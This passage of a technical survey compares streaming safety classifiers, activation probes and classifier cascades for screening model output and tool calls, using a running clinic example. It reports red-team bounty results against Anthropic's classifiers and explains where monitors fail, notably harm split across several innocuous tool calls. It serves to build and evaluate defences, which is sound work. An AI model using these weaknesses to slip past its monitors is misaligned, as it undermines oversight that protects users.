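| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

Most of the damage came from false positives. Some would have occurred even with perfect training labels, because errors add up over hundreds of verdicts on one answer, as they do over the fields of a payload. The team reduced this effect by requiring up to ten flagged tokens before counting an answer as harmful.

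*Run One, Get Two* (2026) warns of the opposite error, where a classifier trained only on labels for finished answers may judge those answers well but fail to detect harm early.

Four recent classifiers are trained on the beginnings of answers as well as on complete answers. They differ mainly in how their developers chose labels for the beginnings.

### Labels for single words

Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) and a dataset to train it. The dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 prompts and answers. A language model labelled each sentence of the answers. In the harmful sentences, a program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left words such as "of" unmarked. The team had first used a language model to pick out the harmful words, but the results were poor.

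In the harmful reply about the tablets, this method would probably mark "stop", "taking" and "tablets" as harmful, although the sentence could still end harmlessly after those words. The labels therefore separate harmless sentences from harmful ones, but within a harmful sentence they can mark words too early. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, also found substantial noise in FineHarm's labels by inspecting them by hand.

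SCM has one component that scores single tokens and another that scores the whole answer. Training reduces three kinds of error together:

```
loss  =  a × (error on tokens)  +  (1 - a) × (error on the whole answer)
         +  b × (disagreement between the two)

disagreement  =  -log(1 - w + w × t)
```

Here a and b are weights, w is the score for the whole answer and t is the highest score of any token. If w is 0.9 and t is 0.2, the disagreement is 1.27. If t rises to 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.09. The token scorer therefore learns to flag at least one token in any answer that looks harmful as a whole. The developers remove the whole-answer scorer after training.

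SCM stops a streaming answer once it has flagged k tokens. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The count never resets, so a long harmless answer has more chances to reach k.

The three sizes of SCM had macro F1 scores between 95.6 and 97.9. The largest flagged 2.3% of harmless answers, compared with 36.8% for the same base model trained on complete answers.

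SCM stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, or roughly 75 words at FineHarm's average length. It has to process harmless answers to the end. The 18% is measured from the start of the answer rather than the first harmful sentence, so it does not show how much harmful text a reader would have received.

Only 160 of FineHarm's 12,837 harmful answers followed a harmless prompt, so the results provide little evidence about dangerous answers to innocent questions, one of the clinic's main worries.

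### The point where an answer turns unsafe

Qwen3Guard-Stream labels every token of an answer safe, controversial or unsafe. It is the streaming version of Qwen3Guard-Gen, the chat guard model that did poorly on tool calls in TS-Bench. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Zhao, Yuan and colleagues explain how they found the point where each harmful training answer became unsafe. For every token:

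1. Several language models continue the answer from that token.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen judges the completed answers. The token is a candidate if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
3. Another model reads only the text so far and decides whether it is already unsafe.

The first token to satisfy both tests marks the boundary. Every token before it counts as safe, and the rest get the label of the whole answer. Without the third step, the boundary would sometimes be too early, because language models can continue a harmless beginning in a harmful way.

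The classifier is a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers attached to its last layer, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks each token of the answer. It flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which filters out isolated errors.

Judging partial text costs some accuracy. These are the average F1 scores on English answers:

| Model size | Qwen3Guard-Gen, complete answers | Qwen3Guard-Stream, token by token |
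|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 |

The averages use the better-scoring setting for each benchmark, which counts "controversial" as either safe or unsafe. A developer would have to choose one setting in advance, so both versions would do slightly worse in practice.

To measure timing, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 harmful answers. The classifier's first flag fell inside that sentence in almost 86% of them. But Kavumba and colleagues report that the marked sentence was the answer's first sentence in 91% of them, so a program that flagged every answer at its first word would have scored 91%. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 answers that also included the model's reasoning.

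### Sentence by sentence

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single token carries too little meaning to judge. Their guard model, released in June 2026, checks the answer at each punctuation mark while the main model writes the next piece, and the application shows only text that has passed. At 80 tokens a second, a typical piece takes 125 milliseconds to write and 36 milliseconds to check, so the reader notices almost no delay after the first piece.

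The "sentences" are only about ten tokens long because the software cuts the text at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. It has no rule for decimals, so it would split "take 2.5 mg" after "2.".

The training data, StreamSafe, contains about 61,500 examples made from 8,900 conversations. A harmless answer supplies two examples, an early part and the whole. For a harmful answer, the annotations identify the first piece that contains evidence of harm. If that is piece 5 of 10, the examples are:

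```
safe      pieces 1 to 4, and one shorter beginning
unsafe    pieces 1 to 5, 1 to 6, 1 to 7, and the whole answer
```

SentGuard is trained first on complete conversations, then on a mixture that gives partial answers four times the weight of complete conversations. For each partial answer, it outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by its evidence. In the streaming tests, "uncertain" counts as unsafe.

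Adding the partial answers to training raised the share of harmful answers that SentGuard flagged within two pieces from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest, a set of chat answers. Yu and colleagues argue that this reflects more than a lower threshold for flagging, because the gains persisted later in the answers. But a lower threshold would also raise detection at every point, and the comparison doesn't include false positive rates, which could help show whether that explains the gains.

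In the main results, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within two pieces across five benchmarks. It also flagged an average of 7.4% of harmless answers at any point, which are false positives. The table excludes StreamSafe, the benchmark that supplied SentGuard's training data, and averages the other four.

| Model | Harmful answers flagged within two pieces | Harmless answers flagged at any point |
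|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.0% | 7.7% |

SentGuard caught more harmful answers early than Qwen3Guard-Stream did, with about the same number of false positives. Its false positive rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2% across benchmarks.

### Forecasting the rest of the answer

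StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues published in April 2026, estimates how harmful the answer is likely to become. Its target is an average over possible continuations:

```
V(x, y)  =  average of O(x, y + z) over the likely continuations z
```

Here x is the user's prompt, y is the answer so far, and O is a judge's score for the completed answer, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Nobody can list every continuation, so the developers sample M of them:

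```
V(x, y)  ≈  [O(x, y + z1) + O(x, y + z2) + ... + O(x, y + zM)] / M
```

Suppose Ms Okafor asks about her medicine and the answer so far is "You can stop taking your tablets". Ten sampled continuations might be:

| Continuation | Number | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| "once Dr Lindqvist has confirmed it", or similar | 6 | 0 |
| Something ambiguous | 1 | 0.5 |
| "as soon as you feel better", or similar | 3 | 1 |

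The expected harm is (6 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 0.35. If the model then writes "as soon", eight of ten new continuations might be dangerous, one ambiguous and one harmless ("as Dr Lindqvist confirms it"), which would raise the estimate to 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, StreamGuard would flag the answer at this point, before the dangerous advice is complete. Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels also depend on sampled continuations, but its extra judge would delay the unsafe label until the text already written was unsafe.

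The developers sampled continuations only to prepare the training data. For each beginning, they drew 16 continuations, four from each of four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and had Qwen3Guard score them. StreamGuard learns to predict the average score from the text, so it does not need to generate continuations while an answer streams. The last token of each answer gets the answer's actual label.

The forecasts therefore reflect what those four models tend to write. A clinic's model might be much less likely to finish the sentence dangerously. The team also sampled continuations only for harmful prompts, since all the unsafe answers in its data came from such prompts. StreamGuard's training, like SCM's, included few innocent questions with dangerous answers.

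The team compared versions with 8 billion parameters on the 813 harmful answers and on XSTest, whose harmless answers share many words with harmful ones.

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged by the end of the marked sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Harmful answers never flagged | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Harmless XSTest answers flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Average F1 on six sets of answers | 81.9 | 80.4 |

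### Probes inside the generating model

The four classifiers above are separate models that process the text again. A probe is a small classifier that instead reads the internal activations of the model writing the answer. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, June 2026) describes a probe that reads one middle layer and scores each token in less than a millisecond. It needs no extra pass through a model, because the generating model has already computed the activations. The team reports that the probe reproduces most decisions of a strong guard model, but describes it as optimised for latency rather than accuracy.

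Probes have the same problem with labels. The *SingProbe Technical Report* compares ways of training a probe on the same data and base model. One method copies the answer's label to every token and weights all tokens equally. SingProbe gives more weight to tokens that already have high risk scores. The harmless opening of a harmful answer usually has low scores, so the "harmful" label has little effect there. On a test of whether probes score harmful tokens above harmless ones, this weighting raised AUC from 0.918 to 0.960. Anthropic's probe uses a similar weighting.

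*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts by giving every token the whole answer's label. After each round of training, it lowers the targets for tokens that come before the probe's own risk score rises. This method needs no labels for individual tokens, but it relies on the probe finding roughly the right place by itself.

Probes often judge an answer by its highest token score, so one alarming word can cause a false positive. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) proposes requiring several parts of the text to support a flag. This improved recall at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over strong streaming probes.

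### When they stop and what they need

| | When it can stop an answer | Harmless answers flagged | Needs the generating model's activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | After k flagged tokens | 2.3% on FineHarm | No |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | After two flagged tokens in a row | 4.6% on XSTest | No |
| SentGuard | At a punctuation mark | 4.6% on XSTest | No |
| StreamGuard | After two flagged tokens in a row, possibly before any harmful text | 4.5% on XSTest | No |
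| Token probes | At any token | 0.01% to 0.04% on ordinary questions, for SingProbe | Yes |

The three XSTest figures are nearly identical, so false positives on that test are no reason to prefer one model to another. The SCM and SingProbe figures come from different data and cannot be compared with these three.

Li and colleagues built SCM as a separate Qwen2.5 model that receives tokens as they stream, although Yu and colleagues group it with methods that reuse the generating model's activations. Li and colleagues recommend it for applications that use an outside company's model. A clinic that rents a model through an ordinary commercial interface could use any of the four separate classifiers but could not add its own probe.

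### Whether stopping earlier is better

Even with perfectly calibrated scores, a classifier will block some harmless answers. If exactly 85% of answers scoring 0.85 would end harmfully, then 15 of every 100 blocked at that score would be harmless. In the tablet example, one of the ten continuations after "as soon" was sound advice.

StreamGuard measured part of this trade-off by changing how it combined the 16 scores for each beginning. Using the highest score makes the classifier respond to the most harmful continuation, while using the lowest makes it flag text only when every continuation looks harmful.

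| Training target | Harmful answers flagged by the end of the marked sentence | Harmless XSTest answers flagged | Average F1 on six sets of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

Moving from the average to the highest score caught a few more harmful answers in time, but increased false positives by half.

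The usual timing measures, "within two pieces" and "by the end of the marked sentence", count any earlier flag as a success, even if the answer contained nothing harmful yet. A classifier could therefore score well by reacting to the user's question and ignoring the answer.

SingStreamBench, a test that comes with SingProbe, is designed to detect this shortcut. Its 210 hand-checked cases include refusals of harmful requests, harmless openings that continue harmlessly, and harmful answers that begin with background information or a disclaimer. A good classifier should flag nothing before the first harmful sentence. The larger Qwen3Guard-Stream model had a token AUC of 0.955 on FineHarm but only 0.868 on SingStreamBench, counting "controversial" as unsafe. SingProbe scored 0.960 on the same test, but the same language model helped label both its training data and the test, which may have favoured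 SingProbe. SentGuard and StreamGuard were not tested. StreamGuard would be at a disadvantage, because the test counts a correct forecast made before the first harmful sentence as an error.

Stopping early is most useful when the application releases text immediately. If the application holds each chunk until the classifier has approved it, predicting harm is useful mainly when the harm would begin in one chunk and become clear only in the next.

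Stopping early saves little computation when harmful answers are rare. SentGuard saved between 64 and 451 tokens per harmful answer, depending on the benchmark. If the clinic's assistant streamed 10,000 replies of 600 tokens a month and 20 were harmful, the highest figure would save about 9,000 of 6 million tokens. The 4.5% false positive rate on XSTest would interrupt about 450 harmless replies, though the real number would probably be lower because XSTest is deliberately difficult. At SingProbe's rate on ordinary questions, four or fewer harmless replies would be interrupted.

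A system can continue an answer after a flag. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens and, after a flag, goes back and steers the model towards a safer continuation. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for 70 extra tokens on average, or less than a second at 80 tokens a second. A false positive in such a system causes a short delay and perhaps a reworded sentence, but the patient still gets an answer. The clinic could also release text immediately while a forecast is low and start holding it when the forecast rises.

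### JSON and tool arguments

SCM, Qwen3Guard-Stream, SentGuard and StreamGuard were tested on answers to chat prompts, in some cases with the model's reasoning. No test on JSON or tool arguments is reported for any of them. Shu and colleagues present their probe as a filter for user-facing text. The nearest evidence is SingProbe's false positive test, which includes answers to Python programming exercises but no harmful code or tool calls.

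Some of the methods would need changes before they could handle a payload. FineHarm's labels depend on parts of speech, which a field name or a file path does not have in any useful sense. SentGuard's rule for cutting text would split the email with Ms Okafor's test results like this:

```
{"recipient": "records@example.
net",
 "subject": "Documents",
 "body": "Please find the file attached.
",
 "attachments": ["results_okafor.
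pdf"]}
```

One piece is just a quotation mark and a comma, and the address is split across two pieces. When the same software prepares training examples, it discards any text after the last punctuation mark, so it would drop the final line.

An application that holds a call like this until it is complete has little reason to use a streaming classifier. The exception is a long argument that the application displays as it arrives, such as the doctor's referral letter. Once decoded, the letter is ordinary prose, which is much closer to the text these models were trained on. Their published error rates may still not hold for medical letters, so the clinic would have to test the models on its own letters.

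## Latency, computing cost and classifier cascades

An agent may need dozens of steps to complete one request, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), so even fast checks can add up to a noticeable delay. Microsoft estimates that each intervention point in Foundry adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, depending on text length and the number of active controls.

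Suppose a doctor at the clinic is ill, and the assistant has to move a day's appointments. This takes 30 tool calls, one after another, with a check before each call and another on its result:

```
30 calls × 2 checks × 0.05 seconds  =  3 seconds
30 calls × 2 checks × 0.10 seconds  =  6 seconds
```

At 80 tokens a second, a model takes 37.5 seconds to write 30 calls of 100 tokens each. Checks that take 3 to 6 seconds in total therefore add between 8% and 16%, or less if the tools themselves are slow. A slower guard model would add more. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, checking a request with Llama Guard 3 typically adds about 500 milliseconds, so 60 checks would add 30 seconds.

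Some of this delay is avoidable. If the 30 calls came in ten groups of three independent calls, the application could check all three calls in a group at the same time. The total delay would then be 1 to 2 seconds, based on Microsoft's figures.

The check on a tool's result can also run while the model writes its next call, as long as the application holds that call until the check passes. The model takes 1.25 seconds to write a call, so the check on the result would finish first. Only the checks before execution would add a delay, which would total 1.5 to 3 seconds. If the check found planted instructions in a result, the application would have to discard both the result and the call the model wrote after reading it.

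Adding another safeguard doesn't have to add much delay. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that Bedrock checks an input against all of a guardrail's policies in parallel. But the customer pays for each policy.

### How Bedrock charges for short fields

Bedrock's price depends on the length of the text and the number of safeguards:

```
text units  =  characters / 1,000, rounded up
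price       =  text units × the sum of the safeguards' prices
```

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price page listed these prices per 1,000 text units in August 2026. The last column gives prices for the interface AWS released in June for checking individual steps of an agent's work.

| Safeguard | Ordinary guardrail | Interface for single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | $0.15 | $0.07 |
| Prompt attacks | Included in content filters | $0.08 |
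| Denied topics | $0.15 | Not offered |
| Sensitive information | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Word lists | Free | Not offered |

The content filters cost the same whether a developer turns on one category or all of them.

AWS rounds charges up to whole units, which makes little difference for a long text but a large one for a short text. It charges for a text of 5,600 characters as six units, and warns that a chunk of 600 characters costs a full unit. Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, ran three checks on a text of 98 characters, and the service counted one unit for each check.

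The four values in the confirmation to Ms Okafor have 185 characters between them. With content filters, denied topics and sensitive information turned on in an ordinary guardrail, the price is $0.40 per 1,000 units:

```
four fields, one request each   4 units  =  $0.0016
whole payload, one request      1 unit   =  $0.0004
```

The clinic would pay $16 or $4 a month for 10,000 emails, depending on the design, so price shouldn't decide its choice. Price might matter more to a company running agents on a large scale. If each of the 30 calls in a task had short arguments and returned a 5,600-character result, the checks would use 210 units and cost 8.4 cents. Checking a million such tasks would cost $84,000, about six-sevenths of it for the results.

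The interface for single steps can take the four fields as separate blocks in one message, but AWS does not specify whether it adds the blocks together before rounding. A developer can find out by sending the same email as one block and as four, then comparing the number of text units each check used. AWS's *Using the API* shows that every response includes this number.

Rounding is most expensive in streamed text, because at Bedrock's default interval of 50 characters each check uses a full unit for every safeguard. The 1,000-character interval that AWS recommends for code uses a twentieth as many units. AWS describes a team of 15 developers whose coding agents exceeded their quota at the default interval, and Bedrock began rejecting requests. AWS puts the load at 1,500 checks a second, which would require each agent to write 5,000 characters a second. At 80 tokens a second per agent, the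 load would be roughly 100 checks a second.

### Checking less text

The simplest saving is to avoid checking the same text twice. An agent sends its instructions and tool definitions to the model with every request. If they total 4,000 characters, checking them on each of 30 requests uses 120 units per safeguard, while checking them once uses four. AWS recommends checking only new text and keeping a record of files that have already passed. It also recommends skipping checks on tools that do not write files or run code, but this would be a poor rule for the clinic, where the dangerous tool sends email.

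AWS also suggests varying the depth of the check. Its sample code searches the text for risky terms, such as "password", and runs every safeguard if it finds one. If it finds only terms that suggest low-risk work, such as styling or testing, it skips the check until the agent saves the code. It checks any other text only for sensitive information.

A word search takes almost no computation, but it is crude. The low-risk list includes "test" because software test files are usually harmless. If the clinic reused the code, an email reading "Please find your test results attached" would skip the check.

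OpenAI uses a trained model for this kind of sorting in its biology safeguards. A fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology, and a check that requires more computation runs only if it does. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a system, including how much computation it required after each change.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Constitutional Classifiers are guard models meant to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates their training examples from a list of what is and isn't allowed, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%.

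That version used one classifier for prompts and a smaller one for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that testers got past these classifiers with attacks that were hard to recognise without reading the prompt and the answer together. Anthropic therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt.

The same problem can arise without an attacker. "Yes, you can take both together" may be sound or dangerous advice, depending on which two medicines the patient asked about.

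The exchange classifier works in two steps:

1. It checks the prompt before the model answers.
2. As the model writes, it reads each new batch of tokens together with everything that came before.

The server reused its processing of the earlier text, as in Claude Code, but the system still used 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model now read the answers. Anthropic used its existing prompt classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, without extra training for the new task.

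To test the system, Anthropic offered rewards of up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single attack that would work on eight questions about these weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure of the system if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the old pair (0.0187 per thousand) and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand).

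With so few failures, the difference could be luck. If both systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 failures about one time in four. The times needed to break each system also suggest that the exchange classifier may be stronger. Four attacks on the old pair worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

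### Two classifiers in sequence

The next system was a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and a larger one reads only what the small one flags. Its average cost per exchange is:

```
average cost  =  c1 + p × c2
```

Here c1 is the cost of the first stage, c2 is the cost of the second, and p is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on, or escalates. Anthropic's first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Counting the second stage's cost as 1:

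```
average cost         =  0.333 + 0.10 × 1  =  0.433
first stage's share  =  0.333 / 0.433     =  77%
```

Running the second stage on everything would cost 1, so the cascade should cut the cost by a factor of 2.3.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from Anthropic's move to newer models and more efficient software. With those changes, the new second stage would have used three times less compute by itself. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the formula predicts from these rounded figures.

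A cascade also makes first-stage false positives much less harmful, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The first stage escalated 10% of traffic, but the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received, so the system refused only 0.036% of traffic.

As in Claude Code, the second stage can't recover what the first one misses:

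```
recall of the cascade  =  share of unsafe items the first stage escalates
                          × share of those that the second stage flags
```

If the first stage escalated 95% of unsafe items and the second flagged 90% of those, the cascade would catch 85.5% of all unsafe items. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%.

Testers found five serious failures in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No attack in the reward programme got answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's. But experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found attacks that worked across the questions.

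### The probe

The first stage accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost, so the best way to save more was to make that stage cheaper. Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the generating model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

```
s(t)  =  W · a(t) + b
```

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t from every layer of the model, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A positive score means harm is more likely than not. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, a score of 3 to 95%, and a score of -4 to 2%.

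A probe that reads the model's internal activations adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 values each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Single tokens can get misleading scores, so during training the probe uses the average of the last 16:

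```
m(t)  =  [s(t) + s(t-1) + ... + s(t-15)] / 16
```

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score -4, the average is -3.25, so the text still counts as harmless. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In deployment, the probe keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The training data has one label for each exchange, so the probe has the same problem as the streaming classifiers when harmful and harmless answers share an opening. If half the training answers with a given opening end harmfully, ordinary training pushes the probe to score that opening at 50%, even if the opening itself is harmless.

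Anthropic's solution is to give each position in the text a different weight in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

```
loss  =  sum over t of  w(t) × error(y, m(t))

w(t)  =  exp(m(t) / τ)  /  sum over all positions u of exp(m(u) / τ)

error(1, m)  =  -log(probability of harm)
error(0, m)  =  -log(1 - probability of harm)
```

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into weights that add up to one and gives the highest scores most of the weight. The constant τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the function favours high scores. With τ near zero, only the highest score would count, and with a very large τ, all positions would count equally.

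The effect is easiest to see with invented scores at just three positions:

| Exchange | Scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged only at the end | -4, -4, 3 | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmful, never flagged | -4, -4, -4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless, never flagged | -4, -4, -4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged at the end | -4, -4, 3 | 1.03 | 3.04 |

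In the first row, the probe scores the opening as harmless and flags the text when the harm appears. Equal weighting would penalize the probe for its two low scores. Softmax weighting puts 99.8% of the weight on the last position, so it barely penalizes them.

The probe can't exploit this by calling everything harmless. In the second row, no position scores higher than the others, so all three count equally and the loss is high. In the last row, softmax weighting also penalizes a false alarm about three times as heavily as equal weighting does. This suits streaming, where one flag is enough to stop an answer.

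Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one, though it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. It also beat combining the two separate classifiers, because the probe's mistakes were less like the classifiers' mistakes. The team chose the best weights for each combination on the same test data, which may make the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

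### The production system

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For these, the system combines both scores:

```
final score  =  0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

Suppose the probe gives an answer a score of 2 and the classifier gives it -3. The final score is 1.10 - 1.35 = -0.25, so with a threshold of 0 the answer would continue. If the classifier had given it -2, the final score would be 0.2 and the system would stop the answer, even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. In Claude Code, by contrast, the second stage's verdict replaces the first.

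Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
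|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute figures fit the formula well. When the first stage uses almost no compute, the average is 0.055 × c2, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433, which matches the ratio of 3.5 to 27.8. Anthropic puts the whole system at roughly 1% extra computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is also consistent with the first version's 23.7%, since 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

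The evidence on robustness is weaker. One failure in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the old pair's measured rate. The last three systems in the table read the prompt and answer together, and they had eight failures in 993,000 attempts between them. If reading the two together made no difference, a total that low would occur only about one time in 20. This is fair evidence for the exchange design, but there were too few failures to rank the three systems.

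When testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking guides, and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question. These changes probably made the testers more effective, which would have made the newer systems look worse.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, relative to the 0.38% published for the 2025 version. Compared with the old pair in the table, the drop is about a third, and the production system refused slightly more than the two before it. The 0.05% also covers all flagged traffic, some of which may have been harmful, so it is not strictly a false positive rate.

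### Google's cascade for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design separately. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to find requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade has two thresholds:

```
probe score at or below the lower threshold   ->  allow
probe score between the thresholds            ->  ask a language model
probe score at or above the upper threshold   ->  block
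```

Anthropic's system sends every suspicious exchange to the second stage. Google's sends only the uncertain ones, and its probe blocks the clearest cases by itself. This saves computation, but no second model checks the probe's confident mistakes.

The second stage was Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the request. Sending it 8% of requests gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. At another setting, the cascade beat Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes of this kind with Gemini.

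Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have taken more than ten times as much computation, so the team instead changed how the probe combines its scores. Some earlier designs average over the whole prompt, so harmless text dilutes a short harmful passage, as it does for a guard model. One new design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. This smooths out isolated spikes, as Anthropic's 16-token average does, without letting the rest of a long prompt hide the harmful passage.

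The two companies differ on how hard probes are to fool. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence. The probes Kramár and colleagues tested also read only prompts, while Anthropic's read the answers too.

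### Cascades for tool calls

Neither Anthropic's study nor Google's tested tool arguments separately. A model writes a tool call as tokens, so a probe could score an email sent through a tool as easily as a chat reply. But Anthropic trained its probe to recognise help with one family of weapons, and Google trained its probes to recognise cyberattacks. These probes are unlikely to flag a polite email that sends test results to a stranger.

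A clinic that rents its model can't add its own probe. The provider would have to add it, and would need to train a new one for each model. The clinic could still use an exchange classifier and a cascade of separate guard models, because these need only text.

Both studies report the computation required but not the delay, which a cascade should reduce in the same way. If the first stage took almost no time and escalated 5.5% of the 60 checks in the rescheduling task, the second stage would run an average of 3.3 times. At 0.1 seconds per run, it would add an average of 0.33 seconds to the task, compared with 6 seconds if it ran on every check.

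The clinic could not count on such a low escalation rate, however. Few people ask Claude about weapons, so a first stage that looks for the topic can clear nearly everything. Almost every email the clinic sends contains a patient's name or a medical detail. A first stage that looked for private information might escalate 90% of them, and if it cost a third as much as the second stage, the cascade would cost more than using the second stage alone:

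```
0.333 + 0.90 × 1  =  1.233
```

At that price ratio, a cascade saves money only if the first stage escalates less than two-thirds of the traffic. The clinic would do better to escalate only rare cases, such as emails to an address that is neither in the patient's record nor on the list of approved contacts. A fixed rule can check that at almost no cost, but an email that passed the rule would never reach the guard model. The taxi email that revealed Ms Okafor's epilepsy would pass if the taxi firm were an approved contact, so the clinic would also need to escalate any email that mentions a patient and is addressed to an outside company.

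## Harm divided among several calls or turns

An agent can also spread a breach like the taxi email over several tool calls. Suppose the clinic's assistant makes these three:

```
1  find_patient(name="M. Okafor")
   result: record 4471
2  save_note(file="note_17.txt",
             text="Take one tablet twice a day. Next review in March.")
3  send_file(recipient="d.haddad@example.org", file="note_17.txt")
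```

Mr Haddad, another patient, receives Ms Okafor's instructions and may follow them, because the note has no name on it. Yet the clinic looks up patients, saves notes and sends files all day, and none of these calls is unusual on its own.

### Why separate scores fail

A classifier that scores each call separately could stop this only by blocking one of the three calls, and it would then block that call in harmless tasks too. For example, Mr Haddad could no longer receive his own notes.

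Adding the three scores together doesn't solve the problem either. Keep the note the same and change only the patient and the recipient:

| Patient looked up | Recipient | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor | Okafor | No |
| Haddad | Haddad | No |
| Okafor | Haddad | Yes |
| Haddad | Okafor | Yes |

Let A be the score for the lookup, B for the note and C for the recipient, and suppose the application blocks a total of T or more. To get all four cases right, it would need:

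```
A(Okafor) + B + C(Okafor)  <  T
A(Haddad) + B + C(Haddad)  <  T
A(Okafor) + B + C(Haddad)  >= T
A(Haddad) + B + C(Okafor)  >= T
```

The first two lines add up to less than 2T, and the last two to at least 2T. But both pairs contain the same six terms, so no choice of scores or threshold works. The harm is a function of all three calls together:

```
harm(c1, c2, c3) = 1   if c3 sends the file that c2 wrote from the record
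                       in c1, to someone who may not see that record
                 = 0   otherwise
```

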